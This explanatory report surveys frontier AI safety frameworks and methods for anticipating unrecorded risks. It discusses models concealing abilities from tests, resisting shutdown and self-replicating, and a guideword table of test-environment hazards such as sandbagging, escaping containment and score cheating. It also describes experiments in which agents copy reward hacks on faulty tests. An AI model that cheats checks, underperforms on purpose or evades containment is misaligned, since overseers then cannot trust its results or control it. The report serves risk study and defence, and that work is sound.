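# Designing security frameworks for AI risks that have not yet been observed

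## What it means to prepare for risks nobody has seen

A security framework for large AI models is a developer's written set of procedures for finding the severe risks its models could create, deciding how much risk to accept, putting safeguards in place and making people accountable for all of it. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability so far reached. Many of the harms they address have never happened. Fire codes draw on a long history of fires, but a framework for frontier models has to cover events that nobody has a record of, such as an epidemic that someone started with a model's help.

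METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first trial to September of that year, the month of Anthropic's first policy. Governments then took up the idea. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Their commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are fairly demanding on paper. The companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not bring down. They also promised to test for "severe and novel threats", and novel threats are by definition missing from any existing list.

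Twelve companies followed through by publishing frontier safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that none committed to a process for discovering new areas of risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller versions by July 2026, though some still lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

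### The four parts of a framework

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk management into four parts: identification, analysis, treatment and governance. It borrows heavily from aviation and nuclear power. A hypothetical case in which criminals use a model to damage a power grid can show how the parts fit together.

In risk identification, the developer collects the harms already described in the literature, then looks for new kinds through open-ended red teaming, which is adversarial testing without a fixed list of harms to check. For each serious candidate, the developer writes a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a particular actor or failure could lead to the harm. For an attack on the power grid, the steps might be finding a flaw in the operator's software, writing code to exploit it, and crossing from the office network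 to the machines that switch the current.

Risk analysis starts from a tolerance, the most risk that the developer will accept. Campos and colleagues give the example of a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That figure would be very high in practice, but it shows the form a tolerance takes. Nobody can measure such a chance directly, so the developer instead measures how well the model performs on chosen tasks and how well the safeguards work. If the model's score at finding software flaws reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a corresponding level, for instance by blocking a stated share of attempts at misuse. Fixing any two of tolerance, model ability and safeguard strength determines the third. Most company frameworks keep only a simpler version of this, the capability threshold, which is a level of model ability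 at which the framework requires stated safeguards.

Risk treatment means the safeguards, which include information security to prevent theft of the model, and limits on use, such as filters and monitoring. Where those are not enough, the developer needs positive evidence that the model is safe. Governance determines who owns each risk, who can challenge that person's decisions and who audits the arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the industry's association, has five components instead of four, mainly because it counts thresholds and assessments separately.

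### Catalogues of known attacks

Security teams also already had catalogues of known flaws in AI systems. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks the main weaknesses in software built on large language models. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Both cover weaknesses that someone has already found and described, whether or not anyone has exploited them.

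ATLAS includes techniques that attackers have not yet used in a real incident, but only if somebody has made them work at least once. MITRE grades each technique by the evidence behind it, and MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines the grades. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. This shortens the delay between a technique and its entry, but the entry still comes after the technique.

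For the 2026 edition of its top ten, OWASP tested its experts' ranking against incident data for the first time. ReversingLabs, a security firm, puts the data at 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The experts again ranked prompt injection first, meaning input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight prompt injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the counts cannot confirm it, because a danger that experts overrate would also produce few incidents.

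Unlike catalogues of attacks, frameworks start with a severe harm and work back to the abilities that would make it possible. Their users also differ. A firm that builds a chatbot on someone else's model needs the OWASP list now, but can do very little about whether that model could help design a pathogen. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) noted that catalogues like ATLAS concentrate on attacks against models, and proposed extending them to attacks that use models against the rest of the world. They also recommended a "functional" approach, which starts from activities that an organisation needs whatever the attack, such as sound governance and protection against insiders. This approach gives some resilience against unknown threats, but they conceded that it is hard to tell which activities matter most or how many threats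 they cover.

### When the model itself acts

Security usually means protecting a system from adversaries, while safety means protecting people from accidents. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for AI, where security guards systems against unauthorised use and tampering, and safety concerns whether they behave reliably and in line with human values. Separate departments can handle the two jobs when a model only produces text, but the jobs overlap once the model works as an agent that can send email, run code or delete files on its own.

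An AI agent might delete a folder it should have kept because an outsider hid an instruction in a document it read, which is a security incident, or because it guessed wrong about an employee's ambiguous request, which is an accident. Withholding permission to delete would prevent both. OWASP calls the underlying weakness excessive agency, and moved it from sixth place to third on its list in 2026. In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, advised assuming that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around what it can reach.

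In a stranger case, an agent fully understands its instructions and works around its restrictions anyway, without any outsider interfering. The developer then faces something like a disloyal employee. Campos and colleagues' category of containment, as Stelling and colleagues summarise it, already covers this case, because it includes controls against both theft of a model and the model copying itself out. The same controls can serve both purposes only up to a point, because a company cannot keep a model away from the systems it runs on the way it can keep out a thief.

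### Three kinds of unobserved risk

An unobserved risk is a harm that AI models could cause but that nobody has recorded. How much foresight can help depends on what exactly is missing.

Some risks have been described in detail but have not yet occurred. For example, people have long described how a small group without much training might make and release a pathogen with a model's guidance. A developer can write the threat model for such an event, test for the abilities that each step requires and prepare safeguards before a model has those abilities. But the developer cannot measure the frequency of an event that has not happened. Campos and colleagues suggest using expert judgement to get a number, by asking a panel which cybersecurity task a model would have to manage to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points.

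Sometimes a familiar harm can come about by an unfamiliar route. Campos and colleagues give the example of long context, the ability of newer models to take in very long inputs. A threat model for biological weapons might rest on the assumption that the danger lies in what a model learned during training. With long context, a user can give the model the relevant papers, and it can help with material that was not in its training data. A developer that had relied on keeping such papers out of the training data would have lost much of its protection, even though the harm it feared had not changed. Developers can identify the harm in advance and put safeguards close to it, where different routes converge, but they cannot list the routes. Open-ended red teaming will find some of them, and developers will have to revise the threat model each time.

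The hardest risks to prepare for belong to categories that nobody has named, so any example has to be one that was named later. A safety engineer listing the ways a machine can fail in 1990 would have had no heading for a machine that deliberately did badly at an inspection, without anyone having designed it to. Researchers now call this sandbagging, and OpenAI's framework tracks it. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows the term "radical uncertainty" for situations in which "not all relevant events can even be conceived". This is worse than not knowing the odds, because nobody can write a threat model for an event that nobody has thought of, or set a threshold on an ability that nobody has thought to measure. Preparation has to be indirect, which means continuing to search for new risks, maintaining the general protections that Ee and colleagues described, and being able to withdraw a model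 quickly for a reason that no one wrote down beforehand.

### Learning from accidents, and why AI may not be able to

Aviation and nuclear power developed their safety practices largely by learning from accidents, a little at a time. Both industries could tolerate learning this way. In aviation, for example, a crash is terrible but limited in scale, investigators can recover the wreckage, and airlines can ground the rest of the fleet. An aircraft type also flies for decades, so the lesson still applies when the report comes out. Engineers also use this experience in probabilistic risk assessment, in which they trace forward from a first fault to its consequences and backward from a disaster to its causes, and assign a likelihood to each step. The results can support very strict standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours,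 which Campos and colleagues convert to one in 114,155 years of flying for a single plane. No manufacturer can show that a new design meets this standard by flying it and waiting, so even in aviation engineers have to anticipate failures, which they do using long records of how the parts fail.

Stelling and colleagues give four reasons for thinking that AI developers cannot rely on learning from accidents in the same way. Some harms could be irreversible or global, leaving no later chance to apply the lesson. Abilities may improve quickly and unpredictably, before adequate safeguards exist. Models might conceal dangerous abilities during tests or get around restrictions afterwards. Finally, competition rewards developers for putting speed ahead of safety.

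These reasons are not equally strong. Irreversibility is close to decisive where it applies, but it does not apply to most of what goes wrong with AI now, and engineers can still learn from incidents like the thousands in OWASP's data after they happen. The argument from speed applies more widely. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later, which suggests that no set of assumptions lasts long, though a company may also have other motives for rewriting its rules. Concealment is the most distinctive reason, because an AI system may try to hide its faults from inspectors and a turbine blade cannot. Competition is the least distinctive, because airlines compete too, but a regulator tells them how much risk is acceptable, whereas AI developers have mostly decided for themselves.

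*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which may favour incidents that caught the public's attention over those that were most likely or most severe.

### Defences with nothing to check them against

The main doubt about preparing for imagined harms is that nobody can check the defences against real cases. A developer that fixes a known flaw can repeat the attack to see whether it still works. But if it builds safeguards against an event no one has seen, and the event does not happen, it cannot tell whether the safeguards worked or there was nothing to stop. Ziosi and colleagues, who want this kind of risk management to succeed, accept that evidence for how well safeguards work on frontier models is severely limited. Many of these safeguards are recent, and some have no sustained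 record of use in real conditions.

At least one company has acted on a version of this doubt. Cohere, a Canadian developer, left radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating models out of its framework because it considers the studies "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This reasoning has some merit, since work on imagined harms takes effort away from real ones, and people can always imagine more harms. But poor studies leave the size of a risk unknown rather than showing that it is small.

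Developers can also test part of the work without a disaster. Red teams can try to get past a filter against biological misuse, even if they cannot find out whether someone who got past it would have gone on to make a weapon. Occasionally, an accident tests the safeguards against a harm that still has not occurred. In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. Ee and colleagues recount that this bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, and the last, a simple low-voltage switch, prevented a detonation. The engineers were right to guard against an accidental detonation that nobody had seen, but they probably overestimated the protection four mechanisms gave, since a single accident removed three.

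## Finding risks that no one has recorded

Before a team can write a threat model for a frontier model, it has to work out which harms to consider, including harms that no one has recorded. Other industries have methods for identifying such risks. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They advised AI developers to use several together, since each has a different focus, but warned that even a combination would not be enough for catastrophic risks.

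A sensible order is to start with the methods that need the fewest resources. A team can begin with written lists and structured discussion, then give testers access to the model, and finally run experiments that try to make a failure happen.

### What incident records leave out

Most teams will look first at past incidents. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect these, and standards for AI risk management recommend incident reports as a source of ideas. But these records are a biased guide to unprecedented events, partly because reporting is voluntary.

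Every entry in the incident databases comes from a model that was already in use. If models had only recently become able to work unsupervised for a whole day, the databases would contain almost nothing about what goes wrong on the second day, and a developer could infer nothing from the gap. Successful defences also reduce the number of recorded cases, as OWASP argued about prompt injection. The worst harms are missing because they have not happened, so a team that ranked risks by the number of reports would put an epidemic started with a model's help at the bottom. Ziosi and colleagues compare past incidents to past performance in financial markets, which is a poor guide to future returns.

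### Lists and guidewords

A risk taxonomy sorts possible harms into categories that a team can go through one by one. People build taxonomies either from a theory of how harm arises or from cases and published papers. Campos and colleagues propose that a developer may drop a category only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and that the developer must write down why. Company practice falls far short of this. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies they studied monitor only two to four areas of risk, and most give no reason for the choice.

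A taxonomy that starts from theory can occasionally turn up a new risk, because it may have an empty box. If the rows are "a person causes the harm" and "the model causes the harm", and the columns are "by accident" and "on purpose", somebody has to think about how a model might cause harm on purpose, even if no case exists. But the boxes depend on the axes that the makers chose. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend taxonomies but, as Ziosi and colleagues report, also caution that a taxonomy without data behind it can make coverage look more complete than it is.

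Guideword studies systematically alter a description of how a system should work. The best known is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which dates from the 1970s and is common in process industries such as chemicals. As *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains, the team divides the system into parts, each with a function, and identifies the attributes that matter for each part. It then combines every attribute with a fixed set of guidewords such as "no", "more", "less", "part of" and "other than". For a pipe, the attribute "flow" and the guideword "no" give "no flow", and the team asks what could cause that and what would follow. The team records the deviations, causes and consequences in a table.

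The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is similar but less rigid. A facilitator uses prompts such as timing or amount to raise "what if" questions, and the group records the risks that come up, along with any existing or proposed controls.

A team testing a frontier model might apply the method to a sentence from its own test plan, such as "the model solves test tasks in an isolated environment". The guideword "as well as" means that something extra happens, and "other than" means that something different happens instead. Four guidewords are enough to identify a fair number of hazards.

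| Guideword | Deviation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No | The environment has no real isolation, because someone left a network route open | Actions meant for a practice target reach a real company's computers |
| No | The model does not solve the tasks, although it could | The team underestimates the model and chooses safeguards that are too weak |
| More | The model has more skill or persistence than the builders of the environment assumed | The model finds a flaw in the barrier and gets out |
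| More | More tests run at once than the staff can follow | Nobody notices a harmful run until it is over |
| Other than | The model gets a passing score by some means other than solving the task | The score measures cheating, and the model may cheat in real work too |
| Other than | The target is something other than a test system | An outsider who never agreed to the test suffers the damage |
| As well as | The model solves the task and also does something that nobody requested, such as keeping passwords or publishing code | The effects outlast the test |
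| As well as | Other agents can read the model's work | One agent's shortcut spreads to the rest |

Hindsight makes this look much easier than it was. The sentence is worth analysing because containing models became an urgent problem in 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the company's incident with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as one reason to strengthen containment. A team working two years earlier would have had no reason to pick that sentence out of its plans. If those plans contained forty such statements with four attributes each, seven guidewords would produce 1,120 combinations, most of them trivial or absurd. The row about the open network route would have been among them, but someone would still have had to decide that it was worth an engineer's time.

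*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) lists several weaknesses of HAZOP. The number of combinations explodes, the results are unreliable when the boundary of the study is vague, and the method depends heavily on how skilled the analysts are and how well they work together. All of these are worse for a frontier model because, while a pipe has a handful of parameters, a general-purpose model can do many things its makers never listed.

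HAZOP also assumes that trouble comes only from departures from the design. Suppose a user lies about why they are asking a biology question, and the model answers it correctly and politely, as its designers intended. No guideword applied to "the model answers the question" would flag this answer, because the model did not deviate from its design.

### Working back from a harm

The fishbone method, also called Ishikawa analysis, works backward from a harm. A team draws a fish, writes the harm at the head and adds possible causes as the bones. The team keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until it reaches something it can fix.

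The first hazard in the table is a model that attacks a real company during a test. One cause is that the model could reach the company, perhaps because the test machines could download software from the internet and nobody had restricted their other connections. Another is that nothing marked the company as off limits. A third is that nobody stopped the run, perhaps because staff read the logs only the next morning. HAZOP would probably have found the first cause, but the third belongs to a different part of the organisation and might have fallen outside the study's boundary.

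The fishbone method takes little effort, and Koessler and Schuett recommend it partly for its simplicity. It is fairly well suited to a familiar harm that may arise in an unfamiliar way. But the harm has to be named first, as the head of the fish, so the method cannot reveal a harm that nobody has thought of. It also handles causes badly when they reinforce one another, because every bone in the diagram points towards the head and there is no way to draw a loop. Ziosi and colleagues relay the example of competition, where one company's haste makes its rivals hurry, which then makes the first company hurry more.

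### How controls fail

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) addresses some of these gaps by examining how a system is controlled instead of which parts might break. Its users treat an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when every component works as designed. Engineers already use it in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages of hazard analysis. The team first names the losses it wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom and what information comes back. Next, it asks how each order, or "control action", could be unsafe. Finally, it works out why each unsafe action might happen, which yields a set of loss scenarios.

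In the third stage, the team asks four questions about each order: what happens if nobody gives it, if giving it causes harm, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence, and if it lasts too long or not long enough. For the order "the security team stops the test", the risks are that nobody stops the run, that the stop wipes the logs investigators need, that it comes after the model has already reached a real system, and that it ends before anyone has found the cause.

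Mylius tried the method on a hypothetical AI company that uses a model as an agent in its own research. The harm to prevent was the loss of confidential work. Several of the scenarios had little to do with the model. In one, staff notice a serious incident but delay the shutdown because an urgent project is nearly finished. They convince themselves that closer monitoring is enough, and the security team lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. An unstructured brainstorm among machine-learning engineers could easily miss this scenario because it involves no technical failure.

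This trial is useful but limited evidence that STPA can widen a search for risks. Mylius worked through a single threat model, traced only four unsafe actions to their causes, and did not examine a real company. No second team applied a different method for comparison, and Mylius accepts that other systematic approaches might have produced similar results. The analysis also started from a loss and a threat model that other researchers had already described, so Mylius used STPA to find new routes to a known harm, but suggests that loss scenarios could sometimes point to new areas of risk.

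The amount of work seems manageable. In a pilot at Google on keeping services running, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that, they reported, would probably have led to the prevention of at least four major incidents if found earlier. It is less clear whether a company that releases models every few months would pause long enough for such an analysis. Some of the diagrams would still apply to the next model, and investigators could check them against real incidents, which is a better use of incident records than starting the analysis from them.

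### Scenario exercises

In a scenario exercise, people reason forwards from a possible future to the harms it might contain. They can extend existing trends for the near term, but further out they have to invent something credible, so the quality of the result depends on who takes part. The exercise draws mostly on expert judgement about technology, business and politics, and it produces stories detailed enough for a team to ask where its safeguards would fail.

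Stories help developers consider the world outside the company. For example, thousands of firms might hand their purchasing to agents built on the same model, and the agents might all react to one false report on the same morning. The methods described so far would not easily produce this scenario. Ziosi and colleagues point to exercises by the British government's technology department that range from the gradual effects of adoption to global catastrophe. They also note that developers tend to assess a model early in its life, while many harms appear only after other companies have built it into products.

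The vividness of a story can also distort how much attention it gets. Koessler and Schuett describe a partial remedy called cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how likely each event in a story is and how much one event would raise the likelihood of another. This at least shows when a story depends on several unlikely events happening together. Stelling and colleagues found concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways in only two company frameworks, Meta's and xAI's. Meta's include the automated end-to-end compromise of a well-defended corporate network. These describe how a named catastrophe might unfold, so they are threat models for expected risks more than a way of finding new ones.

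### Open-ended red teaming

Open-ended red teaming, unlike the methods so far, requires people to use the model. They have no fixed list of harms to check.

Campos and colleagues say that testers need relevant expertise, enough time, and proper access to the model, and that they should explore it systematically. Some of them should come from outside the company, which should promise not to interfere with or suppress their findings. Campos and colleagues cite the testing that OpenAI described for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as an early foundation.

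Most of what such testers find will be odd but not dangerous, so Campos and colleagues suggest sorting the findings in stages. A quick fishbone diagram may be enough to show whether a strange behaviour could plausibly cause harm. If it could, specialists examine it more closely, and if it still looks severe, the developer does a full risk analysis and changes the threat model. If the developer skips the last step, the finding stays in the testers' report and no safeguard changes. Stelling and colleagues scored every company at 10% or less on its commitment to feed red-teaming results into its risk models.

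Red teaming can reveal risks that a discussion would not, because the model's outputs supply some of the ideas. However, testers see a particular model, in particular settings, for perhaps a few weeks. They will probably miss harms that appear only after months of use or with a very large number of users. Their results could also be misleading if the model behaves differently under test. OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get from it. Red-team results call for the same caution, because a team that finds no risks may have missed some.

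### Provoking a failure in the laboratory

Once someone suspects a failure, researchers can build a small, controlled setting in which it would be easy to see. Researchers have done this for the last row of the guideword table, the shortcut that spreads between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, that tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a fault in the grading instead of doing the work. Vaid fixed the design and the main outcome of each experiment before running it.

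Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Agents were not allowed to tamper with the tests or write code to fit them, and any agent that could not finish was supposed to stop and explain why. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test, while a dishonest one could write code that deliberately returned the wrong answer. A program flagged suspected cheating, and language models checked the flagged cases without being told which condition each agent had been in.

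When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if not. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record still cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

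In the first round of the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions that said code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone with that sentence cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents without it. A developer could easily include that sentence in a real system, thinking it a harmless explanation.

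In the largest experiment, Vaid connected agents in networks of 256, with one planted cheater per network. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and none of the work was labelled. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Other experiments also gave mixed results on whether the habit lasts. When agents stayed in the same conversation, 70% of those shown an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. The influence seems to depend on what an agent can see at the time, and Vaid leaves open what would happen if accepted cheats entered a lasting memory or training data.

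The results are a good reason to change how developers test agents for new hazards. A developer that tests agents one at a time would have seen a rate of 7% and stopped investigating. Vaid argues that tests should let agents see one another's graded work. The results also show a mechanism that a team can design against, for instance by accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

These experiments cannot show how often any of this happens in real use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, which left no honest way to pass. Real tasks can usually be passed honestly, and nobody knows how often an automated check in a working system is wrong in this way. The agents' cheating also hurt no one, so the study does not show whether they would copy a violation with visible victims. The first fourteen experiments used a single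 OpenAI model, and five of the six commercial models in the study came from OpenAI. The sixth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model copies more may depend on the setting. Working out a rate for real use from a laboratory result requires other methods, including tests that estimate how often rare behaviour occurs.

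Like the fishbone, laboratory work is limited because somebody has to think of the failure before building the experiment. Experiments can still turn up surprises, such as the effect of that one sentence.

### What companies have committed to

Developers could use any of these methods now. Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, produced the most detailed study of whether developers promise to use them. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria derived from the work of Campos and colleagues. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

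Every company scored between 0% and 10% on finding new areas of risk. On the study's scale, 0% means that a framework does not mention the matter, and 10% means that it barely acknowledges it. Amazon and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA indicated that it might test for "emerging risks". None described a process designed specifically to find them.

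These scores measure what companies' documents say, which may differ from what the companies do. Stelling and colleagues mention that Anthropic published work on open-ended red teaming in 2022 but earned no credit for it because its framework did not include it. xAI, meanwhile, released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had promised. Scoring also takes judgement, particularly in the middle of the scale, and companies get credit for having a process regardless of its quality. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and three of the researchers had helped to write the paper it is based on. SaferAI had also contributed to G42's framework, which came third.

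Several frameworks have changed since the study. For example, it scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic published a new version in February 2026. The overall ranking is therefore out of date. The finding on new risks is more reliable for the period it covers, because it does not depend on fine judgements. A reader who disagreed with half the scores would still find that twelve frameworks do not describe a search for new risks.

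OpenAI made "seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of the five main elements of its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a draft published in December 2023. OpenAI (2023) conceded that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and undertook to run a continual process for identifying unknown categories of catastrophic risk. A named team had to watch for new categories, argue for adding any that emerged, and report to the company's leaders and board every month. The draft also called for safety drills at least once a year.

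The promise was clearer about who would look for unrecorded risks than about how they would do it. The sources it listed were internal monitoring, research developments and observed misuse, and the last two consist largely of things somebody has already noticed. But it did assign the work to particular people, and an outsider could have asked to see what they had found.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, handles the matter differently. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), this was the first revision since the draft. The company now tracks an ability closely only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to harm, and the harm must be severe. The outcome must be new compared with what people could do with older tools. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy, and there must be some way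 to measure the ability. Abilities that fall short of the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm may become "research categories", of which the framework names five:

- long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction
- sandbagging
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which covers a model that copies itself, resists shutdown and gathers resources
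- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological threats

For each of the five categories, OpenAI commits to developing threat models and better measurements, and to sharing summaries of the results where feasible. *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the new version, calls these categories "future-facing". The label fits in that OpenAI is preparing for abilities it cannot yet measure well, but all five categories already have names. The section on deciding where to focus has no counterpart to the search for unknown categories. It has a general "holistic risk assessment", which draws on internal research and, where appropriate, outside experts, and a commitment to review the tracked categories periodically or after significant new information.

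The change has some advantages. A named category can have a budget and a planned response, whereas a standing instruction to look for unknown risks may easily produce empty monthly reports. The research categories also helped OpenAI get the highest score in the SaferAI study for covering known risks. But OpenAI could have kept both the categories and the instruction. Requiring tracked risks to be measurable also makes new risks harder to include, since the newest risks are the ones nobody has a test for. Other framework changes raise a wider question about weakened commitments, but the specific loss here is that the duty to search no longer has an identifiable owner.

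In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists four categories of systemic risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI states there that it has "a variety of structured processes" for identifying systemic risks, but doesn't name any of them. It may well be using some of the methods above. Mylius recommends that developers state in their frameworks which hazard analysis method they use, so that outsiders can judge what it is likely to miss.

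## Estimating when a risk could arrive

Once developers have a threat model, they need to know how long they have to prepare. Lead time is the time between the first usable warning and the risk's arrival. If it is six months, a safeguard that takes a year to build is of little use. Developers can estimate arrival by extending a trend in what models can do, by working out how often a rare behaviour will occur once many people use a model, or by asking forecasters. These methods only work for risks that somebody has already described, so they cannot estimate when a harm from an unnamed category will arrive.

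The developer also has to decide what counts as arrival. A dangerous ability may exist inside a company for months before customers can use it. It becomes much harder to control once it appears in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a recent open-weight model trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The date when a frontier model gains an ability is therefore the start of a fairly short period in which the ability spreads.

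### Extending a trend

Many trend forecasts use a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task in a set, then runs the model on the tasks. It fits a curve to the model's probability of success, which falls from near 100% on short tasks to near 0% on long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%.

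If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a target is

$$t = d \times \log_2(T/H)$$

where $H$ is the present horizon, $T$ is the target and $d$ is the doubling time. A model with a two-hour horizon is three doublings away from a sixteen-hour one.

The estimated arrival date depends heavily on the doubling time, which depends on the period the forecaster chooses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for its older set of tasks over the whole record, but 165 days from 2023 onwards. The difference is larger for offensive cyber skills. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the research firm Lyptus Research found a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. An ability three doublings away would arrive in about 29 months at the first rate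 and 17 months at the second.

AISI tracks its own trend for cyber tasks, using a stricter 80% success rate and a fixed limit on how much text a model may process. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The February estimate was fairly robust, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later beat both trends substantially.

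Extrapolating a trend can predict a capability's arrival more than a year too late. AISI puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there would take just under five doublings, or 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced seven months later, in April 2026, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. That was sixteen months earlier than the February rate implied. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model of its time, which would exaggerate the gap, but probably not by enough to explain all of it.

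### How the cyber forecasts did in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made a more careful estimate of how early Mythos Preview was. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compares each model's score with a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

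This finding is about exploiting flaws, meaning turning a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch AI could not show a similar jump in finding flaws, because no public benchmark for that skill was still hard enough to separate the best models. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was then offering up to $100 million in credits for such work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. A developer whose threat model depended on writing exploits would have had to bring forward its estimated date for the risk by months, but would have had much weaker grounds to do so if the threat model depended on finding flaws.

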